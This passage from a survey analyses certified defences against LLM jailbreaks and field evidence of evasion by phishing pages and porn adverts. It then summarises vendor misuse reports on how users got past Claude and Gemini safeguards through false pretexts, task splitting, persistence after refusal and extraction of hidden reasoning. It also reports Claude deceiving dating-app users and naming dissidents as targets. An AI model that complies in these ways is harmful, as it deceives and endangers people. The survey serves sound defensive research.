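| Yelp reviews, one to five stars (134 words) | 69.3% | 57.2%, 0.61 | 58.6%, 0.75 | 57.0%, 0.99 | 56.2%, 0.77 |
| IMDB film reviews (231) | 93.5% | 86.9%, 2.33 | 88.3%, 2.35 | 88.0%, 2.86 | 88.1%, 2.77 |
| SpamAssassin emails (228) | 98.0% | 97.7%, 5.09 | 97.8%, 5.03 | 97.7%, 6.25 | 96.9%, 12.35 |
| LUN, reliable and unreliable news (270) | 99.2% | 97.9%, 4.83 | 98.2%, 4.94 | 97.9%, 5.65 | 95.1%, 10.69 |

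The paper's main results table mislabels the IMDB and SpamAssassin rows, but another table repeats some of the numbers with the correct labels. RanMASK's radii cover only word substitutions, so a RanMASK radius is a weaker guarantee than an equal radius from the other methods. All the certificates hold with 95% confidence, which is lower than the 99.9% usual for images.

CERT-ED's average radii for emails and news are close to its limit of six words, so a better classifier could hardly raise them. AdaptDel+ roughly doubles them, but 12 words are only about 5% of an average email. Huang and colleagues also report that the median number of texts covered by a certificate rose by up to 30 orders of magnitude. Each further edit multiplies the number of possible texts by a few million, so even the largest increase amounts to about five more words, and most of the extra texts are gibberish.

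### Erase-and-check

Many jailbreaks take a request that a language model would refuse, such as how to forge a passport, and add text to it. *Certifying LLM Safety against Adversarial Prompting* (Kumar, Agarwal and colleagues, 2023) introduced the first certificate against such additions. Its method, erase-and-check, uses a safety filter, a separate model that labels prompts as harmful or safe. For text added at the end of a prompt, the method works as follows.

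1. The filter checks the whole prompt.
2. The program erases the last token and the filter checks again. This continues until the program has erased $d$ tokens.
3. If the filter labels any of these versions harmful, the system rejects the prompt.

If the filter recognises the plain passport request as harmful, the system must also reject that request with up to $d$ tokens added at the end, because one of the shortened versions is exactly the plain request. The proof does not depend on how the attacker chose the extra tokens or how the filter reacts to them.

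The certified accuracy on harmful prompts is therefore at least the filter's accuracy on plain harmful requests, which can be measured without running an attack. This was 92% when Kumar and colleagues used the language model Llama 2 as the filter. A much smaller model, DistilBERT, reached 100% after training on requests from the same collection, AdvBench. These figures don't fall as $d$ grows, but the number of checks rises, and it rises very fast if the attacker can put tokens anywhere. The table gives the number of checks for a prompt of 40 tokens, including the additions.

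| Where the attacker adds tokens | Up to 3 tokens | Up to 20 tokens |
|---|---|---|
| At the end | 4 | 21 |
| In one block, anywhere | 118 | 611 |
| In two blocks, each up to this length | Fewer than 7,000 | Fewer than 190,000 |
| Scattered anywhere | 10,701 | About 620 billion |

For a prompt of $n$ tokens, the computation required grows in proportion to $d$ for tokens added at the end, $(nd)^k$ for $k$ inserted blocks, and $n^d$ for scattered tokens.

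Each extra check can also raise a false alarm. "How do I kill a process on my computer?" is harmless, but erasing the last five words leaves "How do I kill". Kumar and colleagues trained DistilBERT to treat shortened versions of safe prompts as safe. The system then accepted 98% of safe prompts when checking versions with up to 20 tokens erased from the end. With Llama 2, it accepted 97%.

The certificate fails if the attacker replaces a single word of the request, because erasing words can't restore the original. The filter may still recognise the reworded request as harmful, in which case that request has its own certificate. But this depends on the filter's accuracy on wording an attacker chose, and the 92% figure measures only its accuracy on AdvBench's plainly worded requests.

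### Safety detectors with random noise

Smoothing can also cover replaced tokens. In *Towards the Worst-case Robustness of Large Language Models*, Chen, Wei and colleagues (2025) certified safety detectors that label many randomly altered copies of a prompt. Like the proof for images, their proof considers the worst detector that fits the observed votes. The altered copies fall into a limited number of groups, and an attacker's change to the prompt multiplies the probability of every text in a group by the same factor. Finding the worst detector is therefore a knapsack problem, which a program can solve by filling the groups in order of that factor.

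This proof needs no assumption about the attacker's method or the detector, but the radii are small. A detector built on OpenAI's GPT-4o had an average certified radius of 2.02 replaced tokens. A detector built on Llama-3-8B reached 6.41 for tokens added in a padded region at the end of the prompt.

A much larger radius may not even be desirable. Chen and colleagues point out that an attacker who can add 20 tokens could write "answer by refusing and explaining why this is dangerous". The prompt as a whole might then be harmless, in which case a good detector should change its label.

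*Certified Robustness under Heterogeneous Perturbations via Hybrid Randomized Smoothing* (Delattre, Wu and colleagues, 2026) extends this approach to prompts that combine text with an image. A caption and a photograph can each be harmless but form a hateful meme together. Separate certificates for the text and the image don't cover changes to both, because each proof assumes that the other part stays the same. The method puts random tokens in the text and Gaussian noise in the image, and considers the worst detector for both kinds of noise at once. The guarantee covers an attacker who appends up to $d$ tokens and also changes the image by up to a stated L2 distance.

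The method certified an average of 3.07 appended tokens. If the attacker could replace tokens anywhere, the average fell to 0.33 tokens, so most prompts had no certificate for even one replacement. The average image radius was 3.76 when the attacker could append one token. With five or more appended tokens, almost no prompt had a certificate, even if the image hardly changed.

The averages also leave out many failures. Delattre and colleagues selected 400 memes that were unsafe only as a combination, then averaged over the roughly 100 for which at least one method produced a certificate. Certifying one input took about 500 seconds.

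The detector's threshold makes these certificates weaker than they look. Ordinary smoothing requires a majority, but this detector flags a prompt if more than 0.0046% of its noisy copies, or about one in 22,000, look unsafe. Delattre and colleagues took this threshold from Chen and colleagues. A system that tested 10,000 copies of a prompt right at the threshold would have a 63% chance of finding none that looked unsafe.

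In a test with attacks inside the certified limits, about 74% of the noisy copies were classified as safe. This didn't violate any certificate, but a majority vote would have let a typical attack prompt through. A threshold this low could also cause many false alarms on harmless prompts, which a deployer would need to measure.

The results for appended tokens also assume that the defender knows where the original request ends, but nothing marks that point if the attacker wrote the whole prompt. Delattre and colleagues need this boundary because they add random tokens only in the region where the attacker's text goes, which keeps the original request readable. When they added random tokens throughout the prompt at the same rate, with no noise in the image, accuracy fell from 95% to 32%. They also warn that users might mistake the certificates for complete safety guarantees.

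### Noise-augmented alignment

In *Provable Defense Framework for LLM Jailbreaks via Noise-Augumented Alignment* (February 2026), Cheng, Yang and colleagues certify much larger radii. They hide random tokens of the user's text but always keep the developer's instructions and formatting, and they fine-tuned Llama-3-8B to recognise harmful requests from the remaining tokens. With 70% of the tokens kept, they report an average certified radius of 14.6 tokens. The success rate of GCG, an attack that searches for a string of tokens to append, fell from 84.2% to 1.2%.

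The certified radii don't follow from the proof. Let $\rho$ be the probability that all the attacker's tokens are hidden. The theorem requires the winning label to lead by more than $1 - 2\rho$ of the votes, but the proof ends with a required lead of $2(1-\rho)$, which is larger by 1. If the method keeps 70% of the tokens, a single replaced token is hidden in 30% of copies, and the proof's required lead is 1.4. No lead can exceed 1, so there can be no certificate.

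An example confirms that the stricter condition is correct. Suppose one word always makes the model label a request safe. With 70% of tokens kept, that word appears in 70% of the copies, so the vote comes out safe even if every copy was labelled harmful before. Keeping 30% of the tokens would allow a certificate for at most one replaced token, but the reported average is above 22. Even the theorem's weaker condition couldn't give a radius above seven with 70% of tokens kept and the 100,000 copies that Cheng and colleagues used.

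The proof also compares the two prompts position by position, so it covers replacements but not the insertions and deletions in the paper's threat model. The measured drop in GCG's success rate doesn't depend on the theorem. It may well show that the training helps, but it is evidence about only one attack.

### SmoothLLM

SmoothLLM, which Robey and colleagues introduced in 2023, makes several copies of the prompt, changes a fixed share of the characters in each at random, and gives every copy to the language model. A judge, which may be another model or a search for phrases such as "I'm sorry", classifies each response as a jailbreak or not. SmoothLLM then returns a response whose classification matches the majority.

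Its guarantee assumes that the attack suffix, the string the attacker appends, is "k-unstable", meaning that it stops working whenever at least $k$ of its characters change. This is plausible for GCG, whose suffixes are often gibberish that works only in its exact form. If the assumption holds, the guarantee can be calculated from how often the random changes hit the suffix at least $k$ times.

In November 2025, Kumarappan and Mehrotra (2025), in *Towards Realistic Guarantees*, tested the assumption on two language models with seven billion parameters each, Llama 2 and Vicuna. As more characters changed, the attacks' success rate fell quickly at first and then levelled off above zero. They therefore replaced the assumption with a measured probability: when at least $k$ characters of the suffix change, the attack still works with probability at most $\varepsilon$. The chance $\alpha$ that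 a single altered copy doesn't produce a jailbreak then satisfies

$$\alpha \ge (1-\varepsilon)\,P(X \ge k),$$

where $X$ is the number of changed characters that fall in the suffix. Setting $\varepsilon$ to zero gives the original guarantee.

Their example uses a 240-character prompt, of which 100 characters are the suffix. SmoothLLM changes 24 characters, so on average about ten fall in the suffix. For GCG on Llama 2, a curve fitted to the measurements gives a success rate of 4.4% after six changes, so they set $k = 6$ and $\varepsilon = 0.05$.

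1. At least six of the 24 changes fall in the suffix with probability 0.978.
2. Each copy therefore resists the attack with probability at least 0.95 × 0.978, or 0.929.
3. With ten copies, the attack wins only if six or more produce a jailbreak. The chance of that is about 0.00002, so the defence succeeds with probability above 99.99%.

If half the attacks survived six changes, so that $\varepsilon$ was 0.5, the same calculation would guarantee only about 60%.

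The third step requires $\varepsilon$ to hold for the particular suffix in the prompt, but the measured rate is an average over many attacks. If 5% of suffixes always survive the changes and the rest never do, the average is still 5%, but making ten copies doesn't help against the suffixes that survive. The defence would then stop about 95% of attacks instead of 99.99%, and attackers could reuse the suffixes that worked.

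Kumarappan and Mehrotra also assume that the attacker doesn't adapt the suffix to the altered copies. An attacker who knows about SmoothLLM could search for a suffix that survives random changes, and the measured $\varepsilon$ would no longer apply. Chen and colleagues tried an adaptive attack on SmoothLLM, and the models still refused 62% to 68% of the time. They don't take this as proof of robustness, because the random changes make it harder for the attack's search to find prompts that work.

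The guarantee also depends on the judge's accuracy. If the judge misclassifies a harmful answer as a refusal, that copy counts as a success for the defence.

### Disrupt-and-rectify smoothing

Randomly changing characters makes prompts hard to read, which also worsens the answers to ordinary questions. Lin, Niu and colleagues added a repair step in *Guaranteed Jailbreaking Defense via Disrupt-and-Rectify Smoothing* (May 2026). After randomly changing characters or words in copies of the prompt, their system corrects the spelling of each copy, or paraphrases, summarises or otherwise rewrites it, before the language model answers.

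Their theorem applies to any defence of this type. If each of $N$ copies leads to a refusal with probability $\alpha$, the majority refuses with probability at least $1-\varepsilon$ as long as

$$\alpha \ge \frac{1}{2} + \sqrt{\frac{1}{2N}\ln\frac{1}{\varepsilon}}.$$

Here $\varepsilon$ is the chance that the whole defence fails. With ten copies and $\varepsilon = 0.05$, the bound requires $\alpha$ to be at least 0.89. An exact calculation shows that 0.70 is enough, although Lin and colleagues call the bound tight.

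The theorem proves that voting turns a fairly reliable refusal into a very reliable one, but not that the refusal rate is high for any prompt. Lin and colleagues instead assume that $\alpha$ rises by at least a constant $L$ for each unit of added disruption. They call $L$ a Lipschitz constant, but a Lipschitz bound sets a maximum rate of change, not a minimum. The guarantee in the title therefore depends on a refusal rate that someone has to measure for each kind of attack.

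The experiments included PAIR, in which one language model keeps rewriting a request until another answers it, and AutoDAN-Turbo, which combines several jailbreak strategies. The table gives the share of attacks that succeeded against Vicuna and the share of ordinary instructions that it followed correctly.

| Defence | PAIR | PAIR adapted to the defence | AutoDAN-Turbo | Instructions followed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
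| None | 98% | – | 80% | 38.1% |
| Erase-and-check | 6% | 12% | 37% | 19.3% |
| SmoothLLM | 52% | 60% | 52% | 19.8% |
| Disrupt-and-rectify | 20% | 22% | 38% | 36.7% |

The repair step preserves most of the model's usefulness, while the other two defences cut it by about half. But more than a third of the AutoDAN-Turbo attacks succeeded, so the refusal rate for many of those prompts must have been well below the level the theorem requires. Erase-and-check did well against PAIR, although its certificate doesn't cover rewritten requests.

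### Paraphrases and long conversations

None of these guarantees covers a full paraphrase. The spam message above could become "Ring us before midnight to collect the gift you've won", which has no word in common with the original. The two messages are ten edits apart, but the certificate in the example covered only two replaced words.

A radius of ten word replacements around a ten-word message includes every other ten-word message, innocent ones as well as spam. Only a filter that gave them all the same label could have such a certificate, so a better proof wouldn't solve the problem. Very large image balls have the same problem, but it arises much sooner with text. Synonym lists avoid it by allowing only certain words, so they leave out most of the ways people rephrase a sentence.

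Smoothing could also use random paraphrases, since disrupt-and-rectify already rewrites its copies. A certificate would need a proven lower limit on how much the rewritten copies of two differently worded requests overlap. The overlap can be calculated from the number of edits for masking or deletion, but nobody has a formula for it when a language model does the paraphrasing. Measuring it on sample requests wouldn't cover the wording an attacker might choose next.

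Attacks spread over a long conversation are even harder to certify against. Erase-and-check can find a harmful request only if the whole request remains after it erases the additions. If a user splits the request across several messages, each harmless by itself, the whole request may not appear anywhere. Kumarappan and Mehrotra cite earlier work in which manipulation over several turns raised attack success by up to 32 percentage points.

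If a program counts edits across a whole conversation, the count includes changes in the model's replies. If a user changes one word in the first message, the model may reply differently, the user's next message may change in response, and the two conversations can soon be thousands of edits apart.

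## Observed attacks on image filters and phishing detectors

The proofs described so far cover changes that researchers chose in advance. Learning what attackers change requires collecting and examining inputs from systems under attack. Researchers have done this for filters that remove pornography from social networks and for detectors of phishing pages, which imitate the login pages of banks and other companies to steal passwords.

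### Pornographic adverts on Chinese social networks

The discussion forum Baidu Tieba and the microblogging site Sina Weibo both ban pornography. Advertisers of pornographic apps, gambling sites and drugs still post pornographic images there with contact details on them, and alter the images to get past automatic filters. For *Stealthy Porn*, Yuan, Tang and colleagues collected 4,042,698 images from about 725,000 posts between March and August 2018 and searched them for such adverts.

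Ordinary filters miss many of these images, so the researchers built a tool that looks for what an advert can't do without.

1. It keeps only images that contain text or a QR code, because customers need a way to reach the advertiser.
2. It finds each person in the image and traces their outline.
3. A classifier examines each person separately. The advertiser has to leave some of the picture clear enough to attract customers, so one region may be easier to recognise than the whole.
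4. It runs the remaining images through four existing filters, from Google, Baidu, Yahoo and Clarifai, and keeps those that at least one filter misses.

In a test on 500 images that the researchers had labelled by hand, the tool found 212 of the 250 evasive adverts and wrongly flagged 21 other images. In the full collection, it found 4,353 evasive adverts, or about one image in 930. The researchers sorted the alterations into seven types.

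| Alteration | Images | Share |
|---|---|---|
| Noise | 2,130 | 48.9% |
| Occlusion, such as stickers over parts of the body | 1,517 | 34.8% |
| Rotation | 1,083 | 24.9% |
| Blur | 829 | 19.0% |
| Colour changes | 160 | 3.7% |
| A texture laid over the picture | 132 | 3.0% |
| Transparency and overlaid pictures | 46 | 1% |

The shares add up to more than 100% because many adverts combined several alterations, and 816 used at least three. The noise was plainly visible. When the researchers imitated it on ordinary pornographic pictures, their weakest setting had a standard deviation of about 0.29, on a scale where black is 0 and white is 1. That is slightly more than the 0.25 that Cohen and colleagues used for randomized smoothing on ImageNet.

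All four filters missed the same 35.6% of the adverts, and the best single filter caught only 39.7%. These figures make the filters look somewhat worse than they were, because the collection leaves out every altered picture that all four caught.

The researchers also searched the adverts for clear, high-quality pictures that had almost invisible changes and had escaped all four filters. They found none, even when they included images without contact details. To check whether their tool could detect such pictures, they made 200 with a standard laboratory attack on Yahoo's filter. The filter passed all 200, and the tool detected 196.

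The 4,353 adverts were far from independent of each other. Three advertising campaigns produced 56% of them, and one campaign included 1,238 versions of the same picture. Finding no nearly invisible changes in these adverts therefore reflects the habits of a much smaller number of advertisers. If the adverts had been independent, the same result would have meant, with 95% confidence, that fewer than 0.07% of such adverts used nearly invisible changes. The planted pictures targeted Yahoo's filter, so the check doesn't show that the tool would catch pictures designed to fool the tool itself. Advertisers had little reason to make such pictures in 2018, since no platform was using the tool.

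These advertisers are a clear example of Gilmer and colleagues' content-constrained attackers, because their pictures only have to sell something. Yuan, Tang and colleagues warn that their findings may not apply elsewhere, because strict Chinese censorship gives advertisers an unusually strong reason to disguise pictures. They found six such adverts in a smaller search of 80,000 Twitter images. The figures also describe 2018 filters, and newer filters may fail on different pictures.

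### How phishing detectors compare pages

A phishing page has to look like the page it imitates, and many detectors use this resemblance. In *I can't recognize (yet)*, Yuan, Rado and colleagues describe the usual procedure.

1. The detector takes a screenshot of the page.
2. It compares the logo, or the whole screenshot, with a list of well-known brands.
3. If it finds a match, it checks the web address. A page that looks like PayPal but has an address that doesn't belong to PayPal is probably phishing.
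4. If it finds no match, it treats the page as legitimate, because most websites don't belong to any brand on the list.

An attacker therefore only has to prevent the match. The altered logo doesn't need to resemble any other brand, and it can look quite different from the original as long as visitors still trust the page.

### Pages that left a commercial detector unsure

Most laboratory attacks use gradients, which measure how a model's output changes when each input value changes slightly. In *Real Attackers Don't Compute Gradients*, Apruzzese, Anderson and colleagues (2023) examined whether criminals do this too, using data from a cybersecurity company that detects phishing with deep learning. In July 2022, the detector was unsure about roughly 9,000 phishing pages, which the company's experts sorted by hand.

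The vast majority of these pages were unlike anything in the detector's training data, so they may have confused it because they were new, whether or not anyone had tried to disguise them. The researchers then examined 100 of the remaining pages and found techniques that had been familiar for decades.

PromptRiskDB's *Attempted Evasion of ML Phishing Webpage Detection System* appears to describe the same 100 pages. It reproduces a record from MITRE ATLAS, a public catalogue of attacks on AI systems, and lists 11 tactics. Robust Intelligence's *Do Attackers Use Algorithms to Evade ML?* (2023), an announcement of a talk by two of the researchers, also mentions 11.

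| Tactic | Times observed |
|---|---|
| Company name written in another style | 25 |
| Logo blurred | 23 |
| Picture cropped | 20 |
| Company name missing | 16 |
| Logo image missing | 13 |
| Another logo image used instead | 12 |
| Logo stretched | 11 |
| Several forms or images | 10 |
| Patterned background | 8 |
| Login form disguised | 6 |
| Masking | 3 |

The counts add up to 147, so if they describe 100 pages, some pages used more than one tactic. The attackers fooled one component of the company's system, but according to the same record, other components identified the pages as phishing.

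Apruzzese and colleagues found no sign of gradient-based attacks among the pages. They also searched the AI Incident Database, a public collection of reports of harm involving AI, and found no incident caused by such an attack.

However, the sample leaves out the most successful evasions. Draganovic, Dambra and colleagues (2023), in *Do Users fall for Real Adversarial Phishing?*, describe one company's detector, which scores pages by its confidence that they imitate a known brand. It blocks pages with high scores, lets through pages with low scores and queues the rest for human analysts. A page altered well enough to get a low score goes straight to the user, so the queue contains only attacks that partly fooled the detector.

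An evasive page also has to fool people. Draganovic and colleagues received hundreds of pages from such a queue and judged most to be poorly made. They showed a selection to 126 people without telling them the study was about phishing. Some of the fakes were easy to recognise, but others deceived most participants, including IT experts.

Yuan, Hao and colleagues (2024), in *Are Adversarial Phishing Webpages a Threat in Reality?*, ran a larger study with 470 people, using some of the 100 pages from July 2022. Participants recognised these as fakes more often than ordinary phishing pages, so the attackers' disguises had made the pages less convincing. The researchers also made their own evasive pages using four methods, three of which deceived people about as well as unaltered phishing pages. Participants tended to overlook a new background, which can change most of the pixels on a page, but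 a few spelling mistakes made them suspicious. The number and size of the pixel changes are therefore a poor guide to whether a page will make people suspicious.

### Detection failures among 451,000 phishing pages

In *Evaluating the Effectiveness and Robustness of Visual Similarity-based Phishing Detection Models*, Ji, Lee and colleagues (2025) collected a much larger set of 451,514 real phishing pages, which imitated 270 brands between July 2021 and July 2023, and ran them through detectors from published research. PhishIntention caught 53% of the pages and raised no false alarms on 2,500 legitimate ones. Phishpedia caught 70% but wrongly flagged 16% of the legitimate pages.

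The researchers then examined 6,000 failures by hand, 1,000 for each of six detectors. All of these pages imitated brands on the detectors' lists. The researchers couldn't isolate the cause of each failure for the two detectors that compare whole screenshots. The table adds up their counts for the other four, which rely on logos.

| What the researchers found | Failures |
|---|---|
| Logo resembles the brand's own, and the detector looked in the right place | 1,322 |
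| Logo resembles the brand's own, but the detector looked in the wrong place | 276 |
| Outdated logo | 458 |
| Logo combined with another one | 282 |
| Text added to the image | 281 |
| Logo removed | 217 |
| Different background behind the logo | 216 |
| Colours changed | 203 |
| Logo moved | 147 |
| Pop-up window or blurring | 138 |
| Background image | 103 |
| Ten rarer changes, such as a different font or missing parts | 351 |

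The published category counts add up to 3,994 because the counts for one detector total 994 instead of 1,000. About 60% of the failures involved a visible change, and the other 40% had a logo that resembled the genuine one.

Most of the failures in that 40% have explanations other than tiny, calculated changes. In 276 cases, the detector analyzed the wrong part of the page, and in 388 more, the page failed a different check. PhishIntention, for example, also checks for a login form, which attackers can leave out or replace with a QR code.

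That leaves 934 cases in which the detector found the logo but gave it too low a similarity score. PhishZoo, an older detector that wrongly flagged 94% of legitimate pages, accounts for 633 of them. The other three detectors account for 301, or 10% of their 3,000 failures. If attackers made nearly invisible changes to logos, those changes would most likely appear in these low-scoring cases.

Ji and colleagues suggest that attackers may have deliberately altered some of these logos, because many scored just below the detector's threshold. They cite a Facebook logo that looks authentic but has small modifications in areas that may affect the detector. But a resized or compressed logo, or one copied from an older page, might also score just below the threshold.

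The researchers' measurements of image quality can't settle the question. They didn't have the attackers' original files, so they chose a genuine logo for each comparison. One of their measures was PSNR, which is higher for more similar images, and they counted how many logos scored above 4. A score of 4 allows a typical error of 63% of the range from black to white. Changing every pixel value by 8 brightness levels would give a score of about 30.

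The phishers probably weren't trying to fool these particular detectors, which came from research papers, so some of the "evasions" may be accidents. The most common visible change, an outdated logo, could come from an attacker reusing an old copy of a page. When the researchers added more versions of each logo to the reference list, Phishpedia's detection rate for the brands it knew rose from 74% to 88%. A certificate would not have achieved this, because the new logos differed from the old ones by more than any small certified radius covers.

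Ji and colleagues also tested what an attacker would gain from a calculated perturbation. They altered screenshots of 110 brands' pages and paired them with fake web addresses. Phishpedia recognised 68% of the unaltered screenshots as phishing. Calculated perturbations from five laboratory methods reduced this to 59%, and visible changes to 53%. Removing the logo reduced it to 11%. Not all of the calculated perturbations were designed for Phishpedia, so a tailored attack might do better. However, an attacker who can use a simple image editor has little reason to try one.

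### Hiding the page from the scanner

Some attackers leave the logo unchanged but hide it from the detector. A page can, for example, display its logo only after the detector has taken its screenshot. Yuan, Rado and colleagues tested this in 2026 by altering real phishing pages so that their logos appeared gradually. When a quarter of the logo was visible in the screenshot, the detection rates of PhishIntention and Phishpedia fell from 100% to zero. A newer detector, PhishLLM, still caught 30% of the pages.

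The researchers started with pages that PhishIntention already recognised, so the 100% doesn't describe its normal performance. They also showed altered pages to 247 people, who trusted 70% of them. This was a laboratory study, and it offers little evidence from the field. Other researchers told the team that a company they worked with had similar problems, but a slow-loading page can also spoil a screenshot when there is no attack.

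Certifying the detector's image classifier would not help against this attack, because the certificate would apply to the screenshot, and the visitor sees a different picture a few seconds later.

Field evidence is better for other ways of hiding a page. *A Closer Look At Modern Evasive Phishing Emails*, by Boulila, Dacier and colleagues, covers five travel-industry companies that together receive more than 60 million emails a month. Between January and October 2024, staff reported 5,181 malicious emails that had passed every commercial filter the companies used. About half contained no link or other web content, and many of these were plain messages that tried to start a conversation, such as a false reminder of an unpaid bill.

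Another 1,551 emails led to a working phishing page, and 1,137 of those pages imitated the login page of one of the five companies. In 339 cases, the page loaded images such as the logo and background directly from the real company's servers, so those images were unaltered.

The attackers focused on other parts of the system. Some pages used bot-detection services to show security scanners something harmless and human visitors the fake login form. Some emails contained QR codes, which lead people to open the page on a personal phone outside the company's defences. Attackers also registered web addresses well in advance, because filters treat new ones as higher risk. The median address was about 24 days old when the email arrived. A more robust image classifier can't stop these attacks if it never receives the phishing page.

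### What practitioners report

In a 2022 survey by Grosse and colleagues, practitioners asked about securing their machine-learning systems replied, "Why do so?" Apruzzese and colleagues took this as a sign that practitioners didn't regard attacks from the research literature as a serious problem. At a seminar that July, participants from industry repeatedly told them that "real attackers guess".

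Practitioners' interview answers show what they worry about, but they are weak evidence of what attackers do. Yuan, Hao and colleagues point out that interview studies depend on how well the participants understand these attacks. A company may report no tiny perturbations because it has never looked for them.

Apruzzese and colleagues explain the lack of interest by arguing that attackers choose whichever working method takes the fewest resources. In a 2021 competition, teams had to get phishing pages past a detector while submitting as few trial pages as possible. The winners needed 320 trials and the third-placed team 608, and both relied only on their knowledge of phishing. The third-placed team submitted a solution first, and that speed may matter more to a criminal than saving a few hundred trials.

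Large systems also give attackers little information. Facebook's spam detector has four layers, and deep learning is used mostly in the last one, which few messages reach. The system combines results from several layers and doesn't respond immediately, so spammers may not know which part of it caught them, or whether machine learning was involved.

This explanation also limits how well the field data can predict future attacks. If attackers use blur and stickers because these methods are easy and still work, better defences against them could make calculated perturbations worthwhile. This is consistent with Mangal and colleagues' argument that small-ball certificates should be a minimum requirement. But a defender with a limited budget would still have good reason to deal first with the methods attackers already use.

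### Attacks that field studies can miss

An analyst who sorts failures by eye will notice a blurred logo, but not a change of two brightness levels in every pixel. Hand counts are therefore biased towards visible changes. The 200 planted pictures in the study of Chinese adverts partly address this problem. Researchers could run a similar check for phishing by adding pages that contain calculated perturbations to a set of failures and seeing whether analysts notice the perturbations.

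Apruzzese and colleagues describe the lack of evidence for gradient-based attacks as a "probatio diabolica", a legal term for a proof that is practically impossible to provide. They can't show that no attacker uses gradients, and they call for forensic methods that could detect such attacks afterwards.

Targeted attacks are also easy to miss. Ji and colleagues started with 15.7 million reported web addresses, but their software could open only 39% of them. They then grouped similar screenshots and kept only groups of more than 20. This selection would probably have excluded a page built to deceive one company's staff.

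The emails from the travel companies suggest that such pages are common among attacks that get through. Nearly three quarters of the working phishing pages imitated one of the five companies, and the median web address appeared in only one reported email. Boulila and colleagues caution that employees may be better at recognising a fake version of their own company's login page, which would inflate the share. The data also excludes attacks that nobody noticed, since a person who typed in a password without suspecting anything would not have reported the email.

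An attacker with one valuable target has more reason to calculate a perturbation carefully than a spammer who sends thousands of messages. Such attacks are probably rare, if they happen at all, and large collections are poorly suited to finding them.

The evidence comes only from two Chinese social networks, reports of phishing pages, security companies and five travel firms. Draganovic and colleagues had to sign a confidentiality agreement to get their screenshots, and they don't name the company. None of these studies covers driverless cars, medical scans or face recognition at borders. Organisations in those fields may have seen attacks and kept them private, and the AI Incident Database wouldn't include those attacks because it relies on public reports.

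## Observed attacks on deployed language models

People who attack a chatbot usually write the whole prompt themselves, so there is no original to compare it with, unlike a phishing logo, which is often an altered version of a genuine one. AI companies describe such attacks in their misuse reports, and researchers have collected jailbreak prompts from forums, chat logs and competitions. Most of these attacks use ordinary language.

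### Prompts without an original

A certificate covers only inputs near some starting input $x$. For a doctored photograph, $x$ is the picture before the attacker changed it. But if an attacker hides a request for help with forging a passport inside a request for a short story, nothing determines $x$, because the attacker never submitted an earlier version. The starting input could be the plain request for help, which a safety filter should label harmful, or the story request without the passport details, which the filter should label harmless. The attacker's prompt may be hundreds of words away from the first and only a sentence away from the second. If a certificate around the second covered the attacker's prompt, it would guarantee that the filter wrongly labels the prompt harmless.

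A defender can instead centre the ball on the prompt that arrives but, as with images, a wrong label can have a certificate too.

When a model refuses a request, the user sometimes tries again with a disguised version. The log then contains both versions, but the user may have changed every word.

### What users did to get past safeguards

The most detailed public record is Anthropic's *Detecting and countering misuse of AI* (2026). It contains more than 35 case studies of Claude misuse that the company stopped between December 2025 and August 2026, including nine influence operations, six weapons cases and five cases of biological research.

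Many users gave the model a false role or purpose. Google's summary of its *GTIG AI Threat Tracker* (2025), which covers attackers' use of AI tools, mentions people who posed as students or researchers to get restricted information. In one case Google describes, its Gemini model refused to help someone find weaknesses in a system they had already broken into. The person then claimed to be taking part in a hacking contest, got a useful answer, and kept using the same excuse for several weeks.

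An attacker can also build the false purpose into a product. A Chinese company ran more than 20 dating apps that promised conversations with real people but used Claude for many of the profiles. Its instructions to Claude looked like those for an ordinary companion chatbot. According to Anthropic, Claude sent about 2.36 million messages in two weeks, and at least 25,000 people talked to the fake profiles. Claude stayed in its role in nearly every exchange Anthropic sampled. No single exchange revealed the deception, although Claude's reasoning noted the harm in a few.

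Other users split harmful work into harmless-looking parts. Claude refused nine out of ten openly malicious requests from an Iranian user building spying tools. The safeguards were less consistent when the user broke the work into small web-development tasks and spread them over later sessions. A group in Yemen writing missile guidance software also divided its work so that no single session revealed the purpose. The safeguards blocked many of its requests but not all. A purchasing manager in Moscow asked for supplier lists, price enquiries and tender documents, each of which looked mundane on its own.

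A filter that examines one message at a time may correctly label each part of a project "harmless" even though the project as a whole is harmful. A certificate would then prove that this label is stable for every part.

Some users persisted after a refusal. Claude refused to write a weekly report for a Chinese programme that suppresses dissent, but after further prompting it produced guidance that named ten private citizens as targets. In a related case, it complied over many sessions without any intervention. A company that sold election manipulation in Malaysia responded to refusals by negotiating milder wording for the same work.

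AI developers can try to copy a better model by training their own on its answers. This is more effective with a record of the better model's reasoning, so Anthropic tries to keep Claude's reasoning hidden. One organisation obtained it by asking Claude to translate its earlier reasoning into various languages. Another lab sent more than 12,000 requests, each with a different technique, to find out which would reveal the reasoning. Claude rejected the vast majority, but the lab used the successful techniques in a larger campaign.

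An attacker can also avoid a model's safeguards by using a different model. One platform served life scientists in countries where Anthropic doesn't offer Claude. Its developer set it up so that prompts Claude would refuse went to a more permissive model from another company. A certificate for Claude's filter wouldn't apply to those prompts, because the filter never receives them.

### What the reports leave out

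These case studies show that a method worked at least once, but not how often people use it or how often it fails. Anthropic chose the most notable and novel cases and says they aren't typical misuse. When it examined 30 days of activity linked to institutions of hostile states, it found about 35 biological research projects, most of them ordinary civilian science. The refusal rate of nine in ten comes from a single user, and Anthropic doesn't say how many requests it is based on.

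OpenAI's reports also cover only selected cases. *Disrupting malicious uses of AI* (June 2025) describes ten, and *Disrupting malicious uses of our models* (2026) lists eight, mostly scams and covert influence campaigns. None of these collections can include an attack that the company failed to detect, so the most successful disguises may be missing, as they are from the phishing data.

A company also can't see what its users do on other services. OpenAI's *Disrupting malicious uses of AI* (2026) notes that malicious activity seldom stays on one platform and sometimes involves several models. In October 2025, OpenAI described an influence operation, probably from Russia, that used ChatGPT to write video prompts apparently intended for other models. Google's *GTIG AI Threat Tracker* (2026) draws on somewhat broader evidence because it also uses break-in investigations by Mandiant, Google's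 security consultancy.

The companies also distinguish between misusing a model and attacking it. Google (2026) reported in February that it had not seen state-backed hacking groups directly attack leading AI models or products, although attackers were using AI for research, phishing and malware. It also reported that it had often seen private companies try to copy models. A count of "AI attacks" could therefore be large or small depending on which activities it includes.

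### Jailbreak prompts from forums

People share jailbreak prompts online, and researchers began collecting them soon after ChatGPT's release. In *Jailbreaking ChatGPT via Prompt Engineering* (2023), all but two of the prompts relied on pretence, such as a fictional conversation. More complex prompts were less common, which the paper attributes to the knowledge they require.

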